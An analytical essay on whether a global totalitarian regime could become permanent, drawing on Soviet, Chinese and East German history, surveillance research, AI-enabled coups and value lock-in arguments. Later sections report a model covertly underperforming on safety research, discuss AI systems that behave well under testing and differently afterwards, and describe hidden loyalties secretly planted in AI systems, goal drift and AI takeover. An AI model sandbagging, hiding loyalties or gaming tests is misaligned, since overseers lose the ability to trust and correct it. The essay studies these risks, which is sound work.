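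A regime can also learn from another regime's failure. Pei describes how, after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, conservatives in the Chinese party tried to bring back central planning. The fall of the Soviet Union, their model, demoralised them. Three weeks after the collapse, Deng began a tour of southern China to revive market reforms. Foreign direct investment totalled $10 billion in the 1980s and reached about $50 billion a year in the 1990s. The party embraced capitalism to survive, and it is still in power. Comparison with other countries can therefore improve people's lives without bringing down the regime, and may even strengthen it.

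It is also unclear how much comparison with other countries contributed to the Soviet collapse. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, models the economy as a game between a dictator and a producer. Heavy coercion can keep output high and the system stable, partly because of the dictator's reputation for using it. If coercion becomes too costly and he loses that reputation, the system collapses. Harrison finds the Soviet facts consistent with a collapse of this kind that began with the strikes of 1989. A world government could collapse in the same way.

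Caplan doubts that ordinary people's contact with foreigners does much harm to a regime. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the state forbids such contact because citizens would discover that foreigners are much like themselves. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan prefers to explain the ban by the leaders' paranoia. His dilemma is therefore mainly about what the elite learn.

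Emigration can weaken a regime or help it. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands of East Germans left that way, and their government lost control within months. But when Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat in 1980, many of them discontented, Fidel Castro's government survived.

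### A world without rivals

Nobody could invade a world state, and its people would have no richer country to envy or escape to. They might try to leave the Earth, but *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant government could prevent that too. Caplan argues that such a state would no longer need economic growth for military reasons, so it could escape his dilemma by shielding its future leaders from every unsettling idea and accepting the loss of progress. He considers a single world government the most likely route to permanent totalitarianism, though the lifespans he suggested to Wiblin were 1,000 or 10,000 years. At Econlib, he warned against turning to world government as a way to manage other global risks.

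Caplan thinks that several totalitarian states would be nearly as secure as a single world government if they covered the Earth between them. Orwell's three superstates are an example, since living conditions are much the same in all of them and their citizens would learn nothing by comparing them. Such states could still conquer one another, however.

Isolation would also have a drawback for the rulers. A regime that held back science to protect its ideology might never develop the medicine to keep its leader alive, so it could solve the problem of foreign influence and still face a succession every few decades.

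A world state could also produce its own rivals. To govern the whole planet, a ruler would need governors and commanders in every region, each with control over money, officials and perhaps troops. If one province became richer or freer than the others, people elsewhere would again have something to compare their lives with. If that province broke away, it would be a foreign country, with an army and a border that people could try to cross. The Soviet Union, for example, broke up along the borders of its republics.

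A disputed succession is a likely time for this to happen. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought over the throne, and the largest empire the world had seen broke up into separate states that later fought each other. China's Qin dynasty is an even closer parallel. It conquered the last of the rival Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC, under a ruler who sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality. He died in 210 BC. According to the traditional history, courtiers forged his will to put a pliable younger son on the throne. Revolts broke out the following year, and by 206 BC, 15 years after it eliminated its main rivals, the dynasty was gone.

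These cases suggest that life extension and world government would be more dangerous together than separately. A world state whose ruler did not age would avoid the succession struggles that might split it, and the ruler would face no foreign armies like those that defeated Hitler and Pol Pot.

Together they would also remove every cause of the four endings in the table, leaving none in 156 years of rule. That is alarming, but it doesn't come close to showing that such a regime would be permanent. At 95% confidence, a record of no endings in 156 years is compatible with a risk of up to 1.9% a year from all other causes, and at that rate a regime would last only about 52 years on average. The table also can't show what else might have ended these regimes, because when a foreign army destroys a regime in its fourth year, we can't observe whether a coup or revolt would have ended it later.

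## Revolt and defection, and what surveillance and automated force would change

A world state whose ruler never aged would still have subjects who might revolt and soldiers who might refuse to stop them. These dangers come from inside the state, so conquering every rival wouldn't remove them. Digital surveillance might let the police prevent revolts, and machines that follow orders might replace soldiers who could disobey. Researchers have measured some effects of surveillance, mostly in China, but nobody has yet seen a government that could do without human soldiers and officials.

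### How hidden opinions lead to sudden revolts

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini directed the revolution from exile but privately doubted it would succeed, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Early in 1917, Lenin said in Switzerland that he did not expect his generation to live to see the revolution in Russia, but the Tsar fell within about two months.

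Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political view that differs from your private one. In his model, people know that one more supporter won't decide who governs, so they choose a public position for its effects on themselves. Each side has more to offer its supporters as it grows, but people also suffer from hiding what they believe. Someone who hates the government will therefore keep quiet while the opposition looks weak and join once it looks strong enough. Those who hate the government most will join soonest.

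An example with ten people shows how this can produce a sudden revolt. One person will protest alone. Two will each join once two people are protesting, six will join at crowds of three, four, five, six, seven and eight respectively, and the last will never join. At first the crowd stays at one, because nobody else is willing to join a lone protester. Then one of the two people waiting for a crowd of two decides that a single companion is enough. She makes it two, which brings in the other person who was waiting for two. That makes three, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

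A secret poll on the day before this protest would have found almost the same opinions as a poll on the day after. The crowd would also have stopped growing at five if the person who was waiting for a crowd of five had been waiting for six.

Discontent alone doesn't start a revolt, because even a hungry person has reason to wait for others to act. Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence. In one of his hypothetical examples, everyone publicly supports the government, and a small protest would fade. But if people came to believe that more than 20% of the population backed the opposition, its support would grow until everyone had joined.

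A regime can therefore be close to collapse while it looks unshakeable. But rulers can prevent a revolt without winning over the whole population. In the example of ten people, arresting the one person willing to protest alone would have kept the others at home. A secret police force that could reliably find such people might prevent revolts for a very long time.

### Why the Stasi did not save East Germany

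Few states have watched their people as closely as East Germany did. By 1988, its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's records. That was roughly one person for every 60 inhabitants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the informers' main motive was political ideology.

The Stasi still failed to predict or suppress the revolution of 1989, as Popplewell (1992) describes in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*. It knew about the opposition. A Stasi report of 1 June 1989 named leading dissidents, including Bärbel Bohley, who helped found the opposition movement New Forum that September. The authorities had expelled her from the country in 1988 and then let her return.

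The Stasi lacked an accurate picture of the rest of the population. A former officer recalled that local sections gathered reports from a broad range of people, but that provincial offices condensed them, so the original information no longer reached headquarters. Stasi officers also shared the party's ideology. Even during the revolution, they believed that presenting party policy more vigorously would cure the discontent, and their distorted reports encouraged the party to resist reform.

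The decisive evening was 9 October 1989 in Leipzig, where the Monday marches had been growing. DW describes tanks and soldiers with machine guns on standby, and many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. About 70,000 people marched anyway. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the city's police chief suggested a retreat. Erich Honecker, the party leader in Berlin, could not be reached by phone, so the acting head of the local party took it upon himself to revoke the order to act. The security forces, who numbered 8,000 according to *9 October in Leipzig*, withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

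The marchers outnumbered the security forces by almost nine to one, but that can't fully explain why the forces held back, because the Chinese army had cleared larger crowds from Beijing with gunfire. The officials in Leipzig also had to consider what would follow a massacre, since Gorbachev would not send Soviet troops to rescue them. The evening might have ended differently if Honecker had answered the phone.

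What happened next fits Kuran's theory well. About 20,000 people had marched in Leipzig on 2 October. A week after the police withdrew, about 120,000 marched, because it now looked much safer. Honecker lost his post two days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The Stasi had known who the early protesters were, but this was of little use once tens of thousands of people who were on no list joined them.

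### What digital surveillance has done for rulers

The Stasi relied on human labour, and in the city of Erfurt its officers opened about 3,000 of the roughly 90,000 letters posted each day. Software can read every message, and cameras can identify everyone in a crowd. Crowds have protected their members because the police can't arrest everybody at once. If the police can identify the marchers and arrest them one at a time over the following month, a large crowd offers much less protection, unless it is large enough to win.

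*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed test of whether such tools work, matched news reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of about three million government purchasing contracts. It found that when unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies, local police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

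Police buy facial-recognition AI where they expect trouble, so comparing areas that had it with areas that didn't would not show whether the purchases prevented later unrest. The study instead measured how much unrest followed weather that makes protests more likely, since police can't control the weather. The same weather led to less unrest where police already owned more of the AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the AI was combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

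These gains are useful to a ruler but fall far short of total control. In the first comparison, three quarters of the weather's effect remained, and that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. If nothing but revolt could end a regime, surveillance that halved the yearly risk of revolt would only double the regime's expected duration.

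The study also measured local protests, demands and threats, few of which endangered the Communist Party. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. Surveillance didn't stop them from gathering, though it helped the police track down participants afterwards. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

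Surveillance may also lead a regime to rely more on repression and less on public goods to prevent protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) argues that a ruler who can't identify his most determined opponents can spend money on schools, welfare and other public goods, so that moderate citizens have less reason to join a protest. If he can identify them, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that reached different Chinese counties at different times, by comparing changes in counties that had completed the system with changes in those that had not. Once a county had the system, its government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided less welfare and fewer other public goods.

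If Xu is right, better surveillance makes life under a dictatorship worse and the dictatorship harder to overthrow, and both effects bring the dictatorship closer to being worse than extinction. But in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, Steinert (2023) uses East German evidence to argue that surveillance reduces the number of political prisoners, because police who know whom to target can detain fewer people and use quieter methods. Xu and Steinert agree that surveillance makes repression more selective but disagree on whether total repression rises or falls, which may depend on how many opponents the government was previously failing to identify.

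Evidence from more countries is closer to Xu's view. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, found that autocracies that use more digital repression, such as online surveillance and censorship, face less risk of protest. Torture and killings of opponents tend to increase along with digital repression, so leaders don't seem to use it as a gentler substitute for force. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* goes further and describes digital autocracies as far more durable than earlier ones. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a government rich and well organised enough to run a surveillance system would probably have lasted longer than most anyway.

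Most of this evidence is from before 2021, so it predates language models that can read and summarise a whole country's messages. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* that digital surveillance leads Chinese citizens to follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk. A government could respond by punishing more people, but that would make the surveillance more visible and perhaps more hated.

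The same researchers studied such reactions in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, using two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents. They propose that people weigh the benefits of surveillance against its risks, and that their response depends on how intrusive it is and whether they realise the state is using it to control them. A government may therefore meet less resistance if people believe its cameras are there to catch thieves.

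### What rulers still cannot see

The fear that keeps people from protesting also keeps them from telling the ruler what they think. Better surveillance might solve this problem or make it worse. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in their Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make it worse. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, courts and a free press. An autocrat who has silenced those sources might turn to AI instead, but the AI would learn from data that censorship and fear had already distorted. Its predictions would confirm his beliefs. If he acted on them, the results would feed back into the data and make the errors harder to notice.

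The Stasi's failure suggests that AI would solve only part of the problem. A language model could read every local report in full, so nobody would need to condense them on the way up. But that wouldn't help if people had hidden their views from the informers, or if the ruler refused to believe what he read or had his engineers adjust the model until its output matched his views.

Rulers can also try to infer hidden opinions from what people search for, buy or say in messages they believe are private. Xu's argument depends on this possibility. Such surveillance works best while people don't know about it, because once they do, they have a reason to falsify their preferences there too. But not everyone would be able to keep this up all day for years, and a ruler needs to find only the most determined opponents.

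A well-informed ruler might also make concessions in time, as the Chinese government arguably did in 2022. His regime could last longer than that of a ruler who believes his own propaganda, but partly because his concessions would give people less to revolt against.

China's surveillance system still depends heavily on people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei describes it as labour-intensive and attributes much of its effectiveness to the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into neighbourhoods, workplaces and universities. He estimates that around 1% of the population, or more than ten million people, work as informants, a share close to East Germany's. Deng, Demes and Chen also describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*. Pei adds that the party divides the work among several agencies so that no secret police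 chief becomes powerful enough to threaten the party.

Rulers need precautions against the people who watch and guard the population for them, because those people could revolt or defect. A government with ten million informants relies on all of them to keep reporting honestly, and many of them presumably hide their own opinions.

### Coups, mutinies and refused orders

According to Kuran, the economist Gordon Tullock observed that even a very badly run regime can last as long as its ruling elite stays united, and gave Albania and North Korea as examples. Albania's communists lost power a few years later, but the Kims still rule North Korea.

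Insiders have removed far more dictators than the public has. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

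These figures are about leaders, and a regime can survive a coup that replaces its leader. Totalitarian rulers have also been unusually good at preventing coups. None of the five totalitarian regimes in the earlier table lost power in a coup. Stalin had many of his senior officers shot, and Hitler survived a bomb that one of his officers planted in 1944. But insiders helped soften the Chinese regime. Four weeks after Mao died, his successor Hua Guofeng had Mao's widow and three other leading radicals arrested, with the help of the commander of the leaders' bodyguards. This was in effect a palace coup, and it cleared the way for the reforms that followed.

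Popular revolts usually need defectors too. In February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on crowds in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The next morning they mutinied, and by evening much of the city's garrison had joined them. People had thought the Tsar was safe because they believed the army was loyal. But soldiers also hide what they really want, and each has to guess whether the others will obey, so a mutiny can spread the way a protest does.

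Refusals also helped decide how Soviet rule ended. During the hardliners' coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha special forces unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The coup collapsed within days. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar joined young protesters and urged other soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers' refusal brought down the government and the president fled, but power went to the unit's colonel rather than to the protesters.

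Refusal limits a ruler only when enough people refuse or when the ruler can't replace them in time, so a single refusal may achieve nothing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing in May 1989. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, and his army went in under other commanders.

Revolt and defection are hard to treat as separate causes of collapse, because soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when the crowd is large, and the crowd grows when people think the soldiers will refuse. Technology that prevented either one would make the other less likely. But surveillance alone would prevent less than it might seem to, because people still have to act on what it reveals.

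### Replacing the people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this limit on rulers. Anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has always needed many people to fight, administer and keep secrets, and has had to take into account that they might refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a leader could replace the people most likely to object.

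They describe three ways this could put power in very few hands. Leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or an institution. Someone might secretly give a system a hidden loyalty that its other users can't detect. Or a small group might have sole access to systems much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

This would matter even if an army were only partly automated. As Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A modest force of reliable machines might be enough if most human soldiers stayed in their barracks. In Leipzig, the local party secretary could call off the security forces because people were waiting for his decision. An automated force already under orders from Berlin could have acted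 without his decision or a phone call to Honecker.

Automation would make the largest difference in a world state. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, policing the whole world would take about 45 million full-time officers and more than 90 million informers. Any of them could leak, shirk or change sides, and the state would have to watch them too. AI could do much of this work, so the state would need far fewer people.

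In a small early example from China, Beraja and colleagues found that a year after a police department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. The technology had reduced the need for patrol officers, who face crowds and might sympathise with them. But officers still had to read the output and decide what to do, so any of them could choose not to act on it.

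Automating the economy would also weaken another kind of refusal, the strike. Workers can bring down a government by striking because it needs what they produce and the taxes they pay. If AGI could do their jobs, a strike would do the ruler little harm. He would also have less reason to keep his subjects healthy and educated.

80,000 Hours estimates a 5% chance that a dictator would entrench himself permanently if he tried and the technology allowed it, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A dictator who already ruled the world would face no outside resistance, and automated force would also weaken resistance at home. The 5% is therefore too low for a world state with an automated army, though nobody has good evidence for a particular higher number.

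### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI systems would need the systems to do what he wanted, which AI developers can't yet guarantee. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. A dictator might likewise find that his automated police kept missing dissidents, and he might not learn why.

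If an AI system can hide its reluctance to obey, a ruler can't be sure of its loyalty, just as he can't be sure of his subjects' loyalty. He does have some advantages with the system, because he can test it in thousands of staged situations and retrain or delete it if he isn't satisfied. But a system that recognised the tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards.

Unreliable AI is also a poor thing to hope for. A system that disobeys a tyrant might care about his victims, or it might have aims that would be just as bad for them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that governments avoid military systems that answer to one person. Automation could then make a coup harder than it is now, because every machine would refuse an order that some human soldiers would have obeyed. These safeguards have to be in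 place before anyone seizes power, since a ruler who controlled the training could remove them.

To seize power, a ruler may need his systems to obey him for only a few days, but a stable totalitarian regime would need them to keep obeying for centuries, through many replacements and in situations their designers never considered.

Copies of the same AI system are also likely to behave alike. In Petrograd the mutiny spread from one regiment to the next, so the Tsar's commanders had some warning, though they made little use of it. If copies of a single model ran a whole army, they might obey every order for two hundred years and then all fail on the same day because of a flaw or an unfamiliar situation. A long record of obedience would be weak evidence against this, just as decades of quiet in Eastern Europe were weak evidence against the revolutions of 1989. The ruler could reduce the risk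 by using several models, but they might then disagree about whose orders to follow.

Some people would also still have access to the controls, perhaps engineers, a security chief or the ruler's family, but far fewer than in the armies and ministries they had replaced. With so few people to watch, the ruler might find it easier to prevent a coup. But if one succeeded, the winner could take over the whole apparatus at once, without needing the support of any regiment. The new ruler might be milder, as Stalin's and Mao's successors were, but the population would have no more power to remove him than they had to remove his predecessor.

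## Change of values over time, and whether AI systems could prevent it

A ruler with obedient machines, no rivals and an unlimited lifespan could still change his mind, and so could any successor. Stalin's successors chose to end the mass terror, though no crowd or army forced them to. Police can do little to prevent this kind of change, because it can begin with the people who command them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to keep values unchanged for millions of years. Their argument applies to bad institutions and to good ones, such as one that protected democracy or enforced a ban on certain weapons. They have to explain how an institution could remember exactly what it values, how its staff could stay loyal to those values, and how it could stop outsiders from interfering.

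### Storing values and keeping staff loyal to them

Writing preserves values poorly because, for example, we can read the Bible but can't ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning from the institution's founders how their rules apply in difficult cases. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start the mind from its stored state, describe the situation and ask for a ruling.

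Digital error correction could keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and use the most common version. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware required is modest, since going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the amount needed to keep the error rate the same. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the institution would keep complete copies of everything in many places and replace any that it lost.

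Error correction protects data, but an AI's values can change without any data errors. An AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change what it wants. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If the same is true of AGI, learning from a new experience could also shift its goals. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. For example, an AI ordered to protect citizens would have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one.

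Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could regularly reset its AI workers to a thoroughly tested state, leaving them little time to change. If a job required long experience, recently reset systems could supervise the experienced ones and block any catastrophic action. For important decisions, the institution could start several copies of the original mind, tell them the facts in different orders and let them discuss the case. It could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

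If some argument kept unsettling the AI judges, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological development altogether, so that no one ever had to apply its founders' values to anything new. An institution that did this too early might never develop the means to leave Earth, but it could still last for many millions of years.

When they consider threats from outsiders, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power. It could build far more loyal AI systems than there are people and have one watch each person. They think much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution may only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, which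 might do worldwide damage when one institution holds so much power.

### Voting among copies

Some value changes would be random, affecting one AI system but not another. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends handling these by asking many systems to judge independently and following the majority.

Suppose 11 copies vote on a decision and each has an independent 1% chance of having drifted from the original values. A drifted majority requires at least six drifted copies. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of 11, so the chance that exactly six have drifted is 462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵. Adding the much smaller chances for seven or more gives a total of about 4.4 in 10 billion. If the institution held one such vote a year, a drifted majority would occur on average about once every 2.3 billion years.

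An institution that held a million votes a year could expect one about every 2,300 years, but increasing the number of copies to 21 would lengthen the average wait to roughly 30 billion years. Random drift is therefore not a serious obstacle for anyone who can copy minds easily.

The calculation assumes the copies drift independently, though they share the same design and training. Suppose 1% of each copy's drifts have a cause that affects every copy, such as an argument they all find convincing. Each copy still has a 1% chance of drifting, so testing a single copy wouldn't reveal the difference. But there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 11 drift together. That is more than 200,000 times the earlier figure, and adding copies doesn't reduce it.

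At one vote a year, a drifted majority would now occur about once every 10,000 years on average. If one bad vote were enough to end a tyranny, the tyranny's expected duration would be far below the million-year threshold in the earlier example with s = v and a background risk of one in a million. But the institution might recover from a bad vote by resetting its judges, unless they had already done something irreversible, such as giving up control of the army.

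*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance in the share who are right is:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This shrinks towards zero as voters are added if their votes are uncorrelated, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if the correlation is positive. In the example with a shared cause, ρ is only about 0.01, so by this measure the 11 copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Copies can therefore look almost independent on average but be far more likely to fail together than independent copies would be.

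### Evidence that similar systems fail together

Software engineers have long had the same problem. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 such programs for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each program was very reliable, but the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent this. Language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and people have begun to experiment with the idea again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

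Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

Voting can therefore do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

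Copies of a single model are even less independent than different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. On its main set of questions, the correlation between two answers from the same model was about 0.91, compared with about 0.59 for answers from different models. By the formula above, an unlimited number of answers from one model would be worth only about 1.1 independent answers.

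These experiments show that it is hard to make AI systems fail independently, even when their designs differ. None of them measured changes in values, though, and getting a legal question wrong is different from becoming disloyal.

An AI system's goals could also drift between resets. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested AI agents on long tasks and found that all of them tended to drift from their assigned goal under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues gave newer models a similar task, maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Almost all of the models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds.

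The researchers then had the newer models take over from an older one that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, even though their instructions were still to maximise profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in every version of the stock-trading test. A freshly reset judge would face a similar problem, because it would have to learn about the present from records that drifted systems might have written.

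Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect developers to get better at keeping AI systems to a goal, and the improvement between the two studies supports this. But keeping to a goal for 30 rounds is weak evidence that a system would keep to it for centuries.

### How confident Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption are solid. They are less certain that anyone could build AI systems with the intended values and keep those values from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

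They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution would not have to control anything much smarter than its own people. It could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. And the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' values, especially if the alternative was to hand power to successive generations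 of human heirs.

If developers deploy AGI widely before they solve the alignment problem, AI systems with unintended goals will most likely rule the world. That would prevent a lasting human tyranny, but people still wouldn't be free.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that locking in values is feasible, not that it is likely. They accept that almost nobody may choose to build an institution that they couldn't later change. They also suggest that everyone who thought long enough about ethics might reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about ethics could lock in whatever values they liked.

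They do give one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If a society has even a small chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But that state could be good or bad, and entering it would rule out the others, so the argument doesn't show that a lasting tyranny is likely.

### AI systems as successors to a ruler

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, builds on this work and describes how a ruler might use it. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and keep copies of it in several places. As the AI systems under its command learned and changed, the original AGI would check that they remained loyal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying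 on the Supreme Court.

MacAskill also imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army, so Khrushchev would not have been in a position to denounce him after his death. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside it interfered.

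But a government made up of copies of Stalin might be very unstable. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that many human goals are about oneself, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would want to be in charge, and would know what the others were capable of. A ruler who wanted a reliable successor would do better to design an AI that cared about his programme and had no ambitions of its own. But he would then have to solve the alignment problem, which copying a human mind avoids.

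Rulers could also shape the values of their subjects. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents or governments could eventually choose the preferences of human children too. People might also alter themselves. A religious zealot, for example, might make himself unable to lose his faith, whatever the evidence. New generations would then no longer bring new values.

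MacAskill expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He is predicting how much will be settled, for better or worse. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) starting within ten years at more than one in three. Rulers wouldn't need all the technology at once if they could reach the lock-in escape velocity he describes.

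### Miller's dilemma

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any such regime could be permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that living things under long-term oppression will evolve ways to resist it, much as prey evolve ways to escape predators. He asked for a plausible account of how a totalitarian system could survive for more than a hundred generations. In the discussion that followed, he argued that a ruling AI with fixed values and priorities will be brittle, and its victims will eventually find its weaknesses. He added that an AI whose values and priorities can change may keep up with its victims, but the regime will no longer be the same one.

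A hundred human generations is about 2,500 years. So even if Miller is right about evolution, a regime could pass the 1,000-year threshold in the earlier example before its subjects had evolved much resistance.

Other participants in the discussion suggested ways to prevent such evolution. A regime could control who has children, or use genetic engineering to make people docile. AI might also develop so much faster than humans evolve that humans could never catch up. One participant pointed out that multicellular bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, even though any cell can become cancerous. But that comparison partly supports Miller. Individual bodies do die of cancer, and the defences against it have lasted because bodies with better ones left more descendants. A single world state would have no such population of competitors, so no others would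 remain if it failed.

The weakest part of Miller's dilemma is the assumption that a system has to change its aims in order to adapt. A chess program can learn new openings and still aim to win, and a regime could likewise change its weapons, laws and methods of surveillance to serve the same purpose. To do this, its AI systems would need to learn new methods without acquiring new goals. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, nobody knows whether AGI will keep the two separate. If it doesn't, Miller's objection becomes much stronger, and the regime would have to rely entirely on resets and votes to catch changes in the systems' goals.

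### Rot, competition and aliens

The economist Robin Hanson objects that something can last for ever without keeping the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots".

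Hanson explains this decay in *Will World Government Rot?*. Programmers keep modifying large software systems to suit new needs and hardware. The parts become more dependent on one another, so each change takes more work than the last, until starting again from scratch is easier. Legal systems grow more tangled in a similar way, and older firms grow more slowly. A market survives such decay because new firms replace old ones, but a world government might have nothing to replace it. Hanson presents this as a risk and doesn't estimate how quickly such a government would decay.

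An institution could avoid some of this by restoring the original version of its software, but that version would then have to run a world its designers had never seen. Modifying it for that world would start the decay again. Stopping the world from changing would require the stagnation that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, which a tyrant without competitors might accept.

Competition is also the main doubt Holden Karnofsky raises about his own views in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He had argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He thinks technology could remove most causes of instability, including ageing, new generations and natural disasters. But governments could still attack one another, and he sees no particular reason why better technology would stop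 them.

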